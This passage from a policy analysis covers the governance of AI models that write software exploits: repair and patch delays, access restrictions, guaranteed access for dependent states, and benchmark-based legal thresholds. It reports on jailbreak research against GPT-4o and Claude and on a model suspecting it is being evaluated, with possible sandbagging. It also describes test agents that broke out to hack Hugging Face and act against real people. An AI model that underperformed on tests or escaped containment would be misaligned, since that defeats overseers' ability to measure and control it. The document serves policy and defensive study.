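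Criminal law also does little about state hackers, because their governments will not hand them over, and it is usually enforced after the damage is done. The Budapest Convention's committee asked a working group to study how well current criminal law covers offences committed with AI. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) gave the group until 31 October 2026.

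### AI that repairs software

The best test of automated repair so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, which ended in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs. Together the systems found 54 and correctly patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to produce a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average task cost about $152.

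These results show that writing a patch need not be slow or expensive. They are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. But a patch counted in the competition once it had passed the organisers' checks, whereas a real project's maintainers have to review it, make sure it breaks nothing for users, and publish a new version.

AI has also helped defenders fix a flaw before anyone exploited it. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical vulnerability in the SQLite database engine that, according to Google, only attackers knew about, and the developers patched it. Mozilla's work on Firefox with Opus 4.6 was another success for defenders.

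The record for Mythos Preview was much less encouraging at first, because almost none of the flaws it had found had a patch when Anthropic announced the model. That count covered only the first weeks, and a company has to check each report before sending it on. But on 13 May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the National Cyber Director, warning that public and private processes could not handle flaws on this scale.

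Models that can write exploits can help maintainers decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose a project can fix 50 flaws a month and AI tools start reporting 400. The backlog grows by 350 a month, and the maintainers have to guess which flaws matter. Attackers have historically exploited only about one in twenty, which would be 20 of the 400. If a model can write a working exploit for a flaw, that shows the flaw is dangerous and should be fixed early. This is a good reason to give maintainers models that can write exploits, rather than versions that only find bugs.

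### The wait for the fix

A patch protects a machine only once the owner installs it. Verizon's 2024 report found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. Attackers started scanning the internet for these flaws after a median of five days. The 2025 report found that owners had fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as the gateways that employees use to log in from home, over the year.

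Publishing a patch also helps attackers, since a model like Mythos Preview can use the patch to work out an exploit. AI therefore shortens the attackers' five days much more easily than the owners' 55 days, because owners may have to test the patch, wait for a quiet weekend or take a hospital scanner out of service.

Finding flaws faster can therefore leave some people worse off for a while. Revealing a flaw that nobody else would have found for ten years endangers everyone who patches slowly. But if attackers are about to find the flaw with their own models, revealing it gives owners of affected systems their only chance to act first, so early discovery becomes more valuable as exploit-writing models spread.

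How much stronger defences help also depends on the product. Browsers update themselves, so most users get a fix within days or weeks. A factory controller may run for years without a fix, and its owner may do better to take it off the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that under-resourced organisations with old systems will face stronger attackers without being able to adopt AI defences themselves. Giving everyone a better tool for finding bugs would not help these organisations much.

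### Buying time for repair

Supporters of limits can accept nearly all of this evidence and still draw the opposite conclusion. If half of the dangerous flaws stay open for 55 days, defenders need a head start, and withholding a model is one way to provide it. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing. Even Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for the first model of its kind.

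Stimson argues that governments waste the time they gain by restricting models. Open models may catch up within months, and officials who work on access rules could be working on repair instead. While the US government was tightening control over models, it proposed to cut the 2027 budget of CISA, its civilian cyber-defence agency, by $700 million. The criticism of American policy is fair, but a government can fund both access rules and repair, and restrictions without a repair programme mostly postpone attacks.

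The two camps agree on much. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 100 other organisations in an open letter that called cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). The signatories urged companies to fix weaknesses in their own software. They also wanted governments to coordinate communication with industry, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. The members of Congress who wrote in May asked for a plan to handle the large number of reports, and for wider but controlled access for trusted defenders.

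Stamos does not reject all regulation either. He told Virginia Business that rules must be evidence-based, clearly defined and consistently applied. Saxe says he would support locking down a model if the evidence supported it. Both might therefore accept a short restriction on a model that had passed a published exploit test, provided independent researchers and open-source maintainers could apply for access. The restriction should end on a fixed date unless officials can show that defenders are using the time, for example by patching critical systems faster.

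States could also require software makers to fix flaws in their products. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A treaty could extend such duties to other countries and have governments help pay the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code. It might even appeal to President Trump, who rejects global rules for AI, because it would not restrict what American AI developers build. Software makers, including some of the companies now calling for better defences, would bear much of the cost.

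Open-weight models would remain the hardest point to agree on. Supporters of limits want a government to be able to stop the release of an open model that writes exploits well. Saxe and Stimson value open models because anyone can study and adapt them without asking permission, and temporarily delaying a release would not settle that disagreement.

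## The demand of dependent states for guaranteed access

Most countries build no frontier models, and their governments fear a regime that restricts these models without guaranteeing them anything in return. Criminals and foreign spies would still get capable models by downloading open ones, stealing access or lying about who they are. Hospitals and power companies that obeyed the rules would not have such models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such a country could be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence".

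The July tests of Kimi K3 partly support this. The open-weight model failed on the browser flaws, but in one of ten attempts it crossed a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore download and run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network without human help.

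Much defensive work, such as sorting logs or deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model. But a country that wants to find the flaws in its own software before attackers do needs one, because the best models are far ahead of the rest at this task. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that defenders benefit only if their access is reliable and uninterrupted.

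### Europe's five-month wait

The UK's AI Security Institute got early access to Mythos Preview and published an evaluation in April. In mid-May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

The EU had to wait much longer. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission asking it to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also demanded access. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, The Next Web reports, but no European institution could see the findings. IAPP reports that Anthropic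 declined to meet members of the Parliament, saying the invitation had come at short notice.

Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). That weekend Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. They were still talking when the US government restricted foreign access on 12 June.

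In July the Commission presented an action plan for AI and cybersecurity. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations and says Brussels is relying on negotiated access to American models. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the agency may use the model only for defence and did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. By then Project Glasswing had about 200 members, including NATO.

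The American order was in force for only 18 days of those five months. The US government may have caused more of the delay than those 18 days, because even after the order ended, Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations. But Anthropic made no offer until the end of May, and the two sides then negotiated the terms for months. A US promise not to block exports would therefore have solved only part of Europe's problem.

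OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to offer EU bodies access. It offered the Commission its spring cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has never put Mythos 5 on general sale. The EU's AI Act would not have given European defenders the access they wanted, because it gives a hospital or a bank no right to use a model.

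### Reactions to the June withdrawal

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the American order. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). To guard against that risk, he promised more money for France's own AI industry.

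Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more conciliatory, saying it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models and praising American efforts to make companies release them responsibly. But the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders joined calls for AI sovereignty. Tom's Hardware reports that public figures in Britain, Canada and other countries described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure".

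The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models to strengthen their defences. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes it as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The scheme did not protect the allies in the short run, because the first exemptions, on 26 June, went only to American institutions.

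### What middle powers can do

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, published its June comment nine days before the American order. It says middle powers (countries with some international influence but no frontier AI developer) can align with the United States or China, offering a company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. But it warns that this does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis.

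The comment prefers coordination among middle powers. They would use the existing network of AI security institutes to share information about threats and support cross-border rapid-response teams. They would negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, since the companies want their customers' trust and do not want the systems everyone uses to collapse. Countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and the UK could host private channels for emergencies.

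This would help countries respond to an attack, but its bargaining strategy targets companies, and in June a government overruled the company. Middle powers would also need leverage over Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest some, including the Dutch firm ASML's machines for making advanced chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC's chip factories. Using this leverage would be risky for countries that depend on the United States for much more than AI.

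Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy, from August 2026, has several layers because they don't expect any single layer to be reliable. Governments would first negotiate standing assurances like those for energy supplies: published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks its commitments. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. But a European government would be very unlikely to send its power companies' code to a Chinese supplier, so both suppliers would often be American.

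The reserve model should run on computers inside the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The 100,000-chip cluster now needed to train a frontier model costs three to five billion. Woodward and Rogoyski want the weights stored domestically and regular practice in switching to the reserve model, because a government could also close the websites and cloud services that distribute open models. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open models.

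Running a large open model still takes substantial hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Small countries could share the cost, as EU members already do with supercomputers. The reserve would keep routine security work going during a cut-off, but judging by the July results, it would be much worse than the closed models at showing which flaws an attacker could exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that such a fallback is "a floor, not parity". They also warn governments not to neglect ordinary security, which almost certainly gives a poor country more protection than training its own model.

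### Why Europe built Galileo

Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, that possibility was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did this despite decades of alliance with Washington.

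They expect the same with AI, because countries never fully believe assurances about a service that one state controls. They argue that assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because the models belong to companies with duties to shareholders and creditors.

The comparison with Galileo is good evidence that allies will try to build their own models, but not that they will succeed. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and a navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model can fall behind within months. The cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.4 billion in three years. Europe also built Galileo because it wanted its own space industry, not only because it feared being denied access.

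A producer state should still take the comparison seriously, because it loses customers if allies duplicate its models or, as the Stimson Center thinks they may, turn to Chinese ones. Duplication also increases the number of developers that have models able to write exploits.

### What developing countries asked for

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries also speaking for China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for technology transfer, voluntary funding and lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres. Before the meeting, the group had also wanted to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures" affect poorer countries'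 ability to develop AI.

In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, called for mandatory technology transfer and the spread of open-source AI, so that nobody would be locked in to one supplier. It also wanted developing countries to help design safety tests. Costa Rica's representative argued in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* that the countries with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks testers measure. She proposed shared terms and incident reports before the next Dialogue in May 2027, and a path towards countries recognising one another's tests.

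Neither the Group of 77 nor the South Centre mentioned exploit-writing models, but their requests are relevant because a small country with access to Mythos 5 might have nobody to check the model's findings or install the fixes. In *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening session, Guterres warned that unequal access to AI could become a security gap and promised proposals for a global fund to pay for skills, data and computing power.

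The co-chairs' summary listed "access to relevant technologies and resources" among the points of convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, but this does not commit any state to provide access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the process cannot bind the United States or China, and argues that groups of countries that pool their computing power are likely to achieve more. Developing countries would have reason to oppose a treaty that restricted open-weight models, since those are the only strong models that nobody can switch off. They would probably want a firm promise of access in return for accepting one.

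### An access clause modelled on the nuclear bargain

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a promise of access. It recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to help one another with equipment, materials and knowledge, paying attention to the needs of developing regions.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no amounts, deadlines or remedies, so suppliers still decide what to sell. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Developing countries have long complained that these controls break the treaty's promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the treaty, from its main restriction, giving it much of the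 access that members were promised in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

A later arrangement is more precise. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, and a country that meets its safeguards can buy from it if its usual supply fails for political reasons. An access clause for exploit-writing models should be similarly specific. In plain words, it might promise this:

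1. A country that requires tests of such models and accepts inspections may name its main defenders, such as its cyber agency, hospitals and power companies. Within 30 days of a model's first release to outsiders, the producer state will ensure that these defenders can use it on the same terms as similar organisations at home.
2. The producer state may suspend access only on published grounds and with 30 days' notice. In an emergency it may act immediately, but the suspension ends after 14 days unless an independent panel extends it.
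3. During a suspension, the defenders may keep using the previous model unless the panel finds that it poses the same danger.
4. The defenders will use the models only to protect systems, and will report the flaws they find to the software's maker. A country that breaks this rule loses its access.
5. Richer countries will help poorer ones pay for computing power and trained staff.

Under the first promise, ENISA would have had access to Mythos Preview in early May. Under the second, the June order would have lapsed after two weeks unless the panel had approved it. The producer state would need a law requiring its companies to give the named defenders access, a much bigger commitment than a promise not to interfere.

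Dependent states have less to offer than non-nuclear states did under the nuclear treaty, because a promise not to build frontier models means little if they could not build them anyway. They could offer to pass the testing laws, enforce limits on chip exports and refuse to host data centres for developers trying to escape the rules. Producer states would value this, because the treaty would not work if such developers had a safe haven. Producer states may also demand more over time. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American AI technology, and a producer state could attach similar conditions to defensive tools unless the treaty ruled them out.

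### Would wider access mean more leaks?

Every new user is another person whom an attacker can bribe, deceive or hack. Outsiders had already gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor by the spring. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

Giving access to one cyber agency in each of the 193 UN member states would only roughly double the 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, although including those states' hospitals and power companies would add many more. These users would not need the model's weights. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer could watch for misuse and cut off accounts, as Anthropic did with spies in 2025.

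Governments that hack pose a harder problem. Britain's civilian cyber-defence centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency. An agency that finds a flaw while checking its own country's systems can secretly keep it for use against another country, so the fourth promise would be very hard to enforce. The same is true of the American agencies that already have these models, which makes this risk a poor reason to exclude only foreign agencies.

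A producer state that does not trust a government with the model could share its results instead. The developer would scan widely used software and report flaws to the software's makers, and foreign authorities would learn which products needed urgent updates. This would address much of the complaint from the European finance ministers, who wanted to know about flaws in software their banks relied on. It would work less well for programs that a country has written for its own power grid or tax office, because the government would have to show that code to a foreign company.

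## Whether exploit-generation ability can be measured well enough for a legal threshold

Treaties, export licences, testing laws and access guarantees would each apply only to some models, so their drafters have to specify which. A capability threshold that a court could enforce needs a definition of the ability, a test for it, a cutoff score, and a rule for doubtful results. Drafters can easily overlook the last. Suppose a law covers any model that turns at least 25% of a set of known flaws into working exploits, and a model scores 27% one week and 23% the next. Without a rule for doubtful results, the regulator will rely on the first score and the developer on the second.

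### Counting operations or measuring ability

Two auditors who count the training compute of the same run should get nearly the same number, but that number takes no account of scaffolds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, a company can build a scaffold around somebody else's model without taking on the developer's duties under EU law, however much the scaffold improves the model's attacks. Under guidance that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses none.

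Companies' safety frameworks set thresholds by ability, but their wording leaves much open to interpretation. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches the "Critical" level if it can develop zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets its threshold at the point where a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold.

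None of these definitions states which targets count, how many the model must break or how many attempts it gets, so a regulator could not work with them, although a company's safety team can because it decides what they mean. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

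### Forty-one flaws in a browser engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is much closer to a legal test. It uses 41 flaws in the V8 browser engine, all of which Google has already fixed. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on the same flaws in July. For each flaw, a model gets a description and the text of the fix, then has 300 turns to write an exploit. A turn is one round of reasoning and one action. The engine's normal defences stay on. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw in well-defended software, not whether it can find one.

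A grading program checks for 16 achievements, which Lee and Brumley arrange in five stages, from running the faulty code to taking over the process. To check whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the program hides a random number there and compares it with what the exploit returns. It repeats the check three times with new numbers, so a model cannot pass by copying an answer from a published write-up. Models submitted 429 exploits that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none got credit.

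The table covers four of the nine models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
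| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

A law that counted the flaws a model triggered would put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview. If it counted only the flaws on which a model ran its own code, Mythos Preview would score 18 and GPT-5.5 zero. A law should specify the second measure, because the damage comes from running code.

ExploitBench's published score would be a bad choice for a legal threshold. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is the average share of the 16 achievements that a model reached. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32% without running its own code on any of the 41 targets. A legal threshold of "25% on ExploitBench" would cover that model even if legislators did not intend it to.

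A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Lee and Brumley count a flaw if the model succeeds in any of three runs. A model that succeeds in 10% of single runs on every flaw would score about 27% under that rule (1 − 0.9³), so it would exceed a 25% threshold with no change in ability.

Small changes to the scaffold can also raise or lower a model's score. In one set of runs, the researchers' software sent the model messages during the run, such as a reminder to submit whatever it had. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws instead of 18. Inside OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw, and the average run cost a fifth as much.

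Lee and Brumley don't claim to measure real attacks. An attacker also has to hide from security software and may not know exactly which version of a program the target runs, and the benchmark covers neither problem. The benchmark and its code are also public, so a developer could train a model on the flaws it tests, and a legal test would need to use secret ones.

Expert opinion is not a safe substitute for testing. In one case, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw using an approach that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably.

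### Simulated networks

Breaking into an organisation usually takes more than one exploit, so the UK's AI Security Institute also builds simulated networks and counts how often a model takes over the whole network. One, The Last Ones, is the weakly defended company network that Kimi K3 took over once in ten attempts. In April 2026, according to the technology site The Decoder, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

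A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version did better on The Last Ones and also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Both versions had the same name, so a test result used for legal purposes has to identify the exact version tested.

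The hardest network is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run.

| Simulated network | Model | Results published | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
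| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists some reasons for caution. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, a set-up error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a security team might have stopped this one, but many small organisations have nobody watching their networks either.

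A model can sometimes take over a weakly defended network by using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, without writing a new exploit. A network takeover test is therefore a loose measure of exploit generation, but it covers the kind of intrusion the spies carried out in 2025, which an exploit test would miss.

Different tests can also rank the same models differently. On the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics emphasised the two models' similar results on a range of benchmarks. On ExploitBench, the models' scores differed widely. Whether a law covered GPT-5.5 could therefore depend on which test the drafters had named.

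### How much doubt a small test leaves

Suppose a regulator gives a model 41 pass-or-fail tasks and it passes 13, or 32%. The regulator wants to estimate the model's true rate, the share it would pass in a very large set of similar tasks. The uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 tests out of 100. Here it runs from about 20% to 47%. If the legal threshold is 25%, neither the regulator nor the developer can show from this result whether the model has crossed it.

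On a test of this size, the interval includes the 25% line for any result from 5 to 15 passes. A model is clearly above the line only with 16 or more passes, and clearly below it only with 4 or fewer.

Four times as many tasks would be barely enough to settle the matter. A result of 52 passes in 164 is also 32%, with an interval from 25.1% to 39%. The computing would be affordable. Lee and Brumley spent about $204 per run on Mythos Preview, so three runs on each of 164 flaws would cost around $100,000. Finding 164 suitable flaws, building a test environment for each and keeping them all secret would be much harder.

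Official testers already publish such intervals, for example in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. But an interval accounts only for random variation. Using it for a legal threshold also requires assuming that the tasks fairly represent what the law covers. All of ExploitBench's flaws come from one program, V8. A model could be much better or worse at attacking Linux or a hospital database, and adding more V8 flaws would not reduce that uncertainty.

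Luck can affect the results even more when a model makes only ten attempts on a simulated network. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 11% to 60%, and six in ten with 31% to 83%. Based on those numbers alone, the newer version of Mythos Preview might have been no better than the old one. But the newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its higher score.

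Extreme results are far easier to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which puts its true success rate above about 75%, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Legislators could therefore base the threshold on a task where models tend to go quickly from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. Fewer models would then have results close enough to the threshold to dispute.

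### Errors that more tasks would not fix

A bigger test does not help if the grader counts the wrong thing. Riegler and colleagues used five copies of a small 1.2-billion-parameter model to try to get harmful help from two much larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each copy had its own strategy, such as role-play or disguised wording, and over 15 rounds the group kept and recombined whatever had worked. The 225 attacks on each target asked for instructions for explosives, a phishing email or help with hacking a computer system. A Claude model judged GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o judged Claude Sonnet 4's.

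According to these judges, the attacks had compromised GPT-4o 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 40%. One of the researchers then read every answer the judges had marked as a success and kept only those with specific, usable instructions for causing harm. GPT-4o's rate fell to 46% and Claude's to zero. As a judge, GPT-4o had often misclassified Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. A purchasing rule that excluded every model with a rate above 30% would have excluded both models based on the judges' rates.

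The zero is probably a little too low. One person made all the decisions in a single pass without recording them individually, and three automated graders using a published scoring guide counted 2% to 12% of Claude's answers as harmful. Both models tested were out of date by mid-2026. Still, the gap between the two models was very large under every grader, and the original figures of 61% and 40% had mostly hidden it.

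A regulator can avoid this mistake with exploits because a program can check whether an exploit works. The mistake is more likely when testers measure safeguards, since a model can answer a hacking question at length without giving the attacker anything new. The dispute over the June export order was partly about this. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, that rates a bypass of a model's safeguards from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much ability the bypass adds, how widely it works, how easily attackers could use it and how easily they could discover it. A bypass scores zero if a publicly available tool would give an equivalent result with similar time and expertise.

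If Anthropic was right that eight other models could do the task behind the June order, that bypass would presumably have scored zero on the scale. A government should compare a bypass with what attackers can already get, and in June there was no agreed way to do that. But it shouldn't simply adopt a scale drafted by a company whose products would be rated on it.

Riegler and colleagues also tested how much of a system's success is due to the model. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and built a pipeline that combined the same 1.2-billion-parameter model with pattern-matching rules, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model triggered none of the flaws, as measured by crash verification, although it pointed to the right line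 of code for two of them.

This experiment is weak evidence that scaffolds make strong models dangerous. The researchers had refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws, and conventional tools did nearly all the work. The one discovery they credited to the model duplicated what another part of the pipeline had found. Someone who saw only the total could easily have concluded that a tiny model was expert at finding bugs.

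The evidence on stronger models is better. Riegler and colleagues describe a study of a system called AgentFlow, in which researchers kept the model the same and compared scaffolds on a benchmark of 89 tasks. Scores ranged from 20% to 80%. An automated search for better scaffolds then helped an open-weight model find ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser, including two critical sandbox escapes. The model also matters. In ExploitBench, no scaffold that Lee and Brumley tried brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview.

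A developer's test result is therefore a minimum that somebody with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed. Testers also have less time than they would like to find the true limit. Some say in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get far less time with models before release, while the cost of computing has soared. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls the need for better measurement tools urgent.

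Riegler and colleagues conclude that whoever builds and controls a scaffold should have to assess what the whole system can do. EU law has no clear category for this person, who may have neither trained the model nor put a product on the market. A duty to assess the whole system would make the published figures more reliable. The researchers accept that attackers would ignore it, and they still consider limits on models necessary.

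### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. The institute was testing alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, so the figure doesn't show that the model held back on hacking tasks. But a model that can recognise a test could in principle do badly on purpose, and earlier research has found that models are capable of this.

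A model can deliberately fail an exploit test, but it can't fake taking over a program when the grader checks the result. A regulator can therefore trust a high score much more than a low one.

Testers can check whether a model got a low score because it was holding back. They can briefly train it on similar tasks, which may bring out a hidden ability, or compare its score with what it does for ordinary users. They can also read its written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. Reading the reasoning may become less useful, because the institute finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

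### Tests that break out

A hacking test can cause a real break-in, as OpenAI's evaluation did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The models got in by obtaining credentials and finding a previously unknown vulnerability. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI for isolating the test poorly. They disagree with the many news reports that said the models had gone rogue, because the models had been instructed to find complex paths through a computer system. They also complain that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies run their models.

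Government testers can make the same mistake. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its agents had gone beyond their task during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then limited internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. It was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. A law that sends every powerful model to a government laboratory should therefore impose containment rules on the laboratory as well as the developer.

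Some of these rules already exist as advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in November 2026, advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and network access. It also advises them to give the agent credentials that expire quickly, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and never rely on instructions or the model's own safeguards alone. The last rule is essential here because testers often switch the safeguards off to measure a model's full ability.

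Strong containment is not enough if nobody notices an agent escaping. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the laboratories quickly tightened security after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with the models.

Containment also makes a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or download tools as an attacker would, so it will probably score lower. Testers could partly make up for this by putting saved copies of public websites and common tools inside the sealed network.

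### A clause that allows for error

A threshold can survive most of these problems if the law treats a test score as an estimate. The clause could read roughly as follows, with 25% standing in for whatever line the parties choose:

1. A model is covered if, without human help, it can turn at least 25% of the test vulnerabilities into exploits that run an attacker's code. The vulnerabilities come from several kinds of widely used software, with normal defences on. A model is also covered if it takes over a simulated network with active defenders in most attempts.
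2. The exploit test has at least 160 secret tasks, a fixed number of attempts and a program that grades each task as pass or fail. Testers replace a third of the tasks every year.
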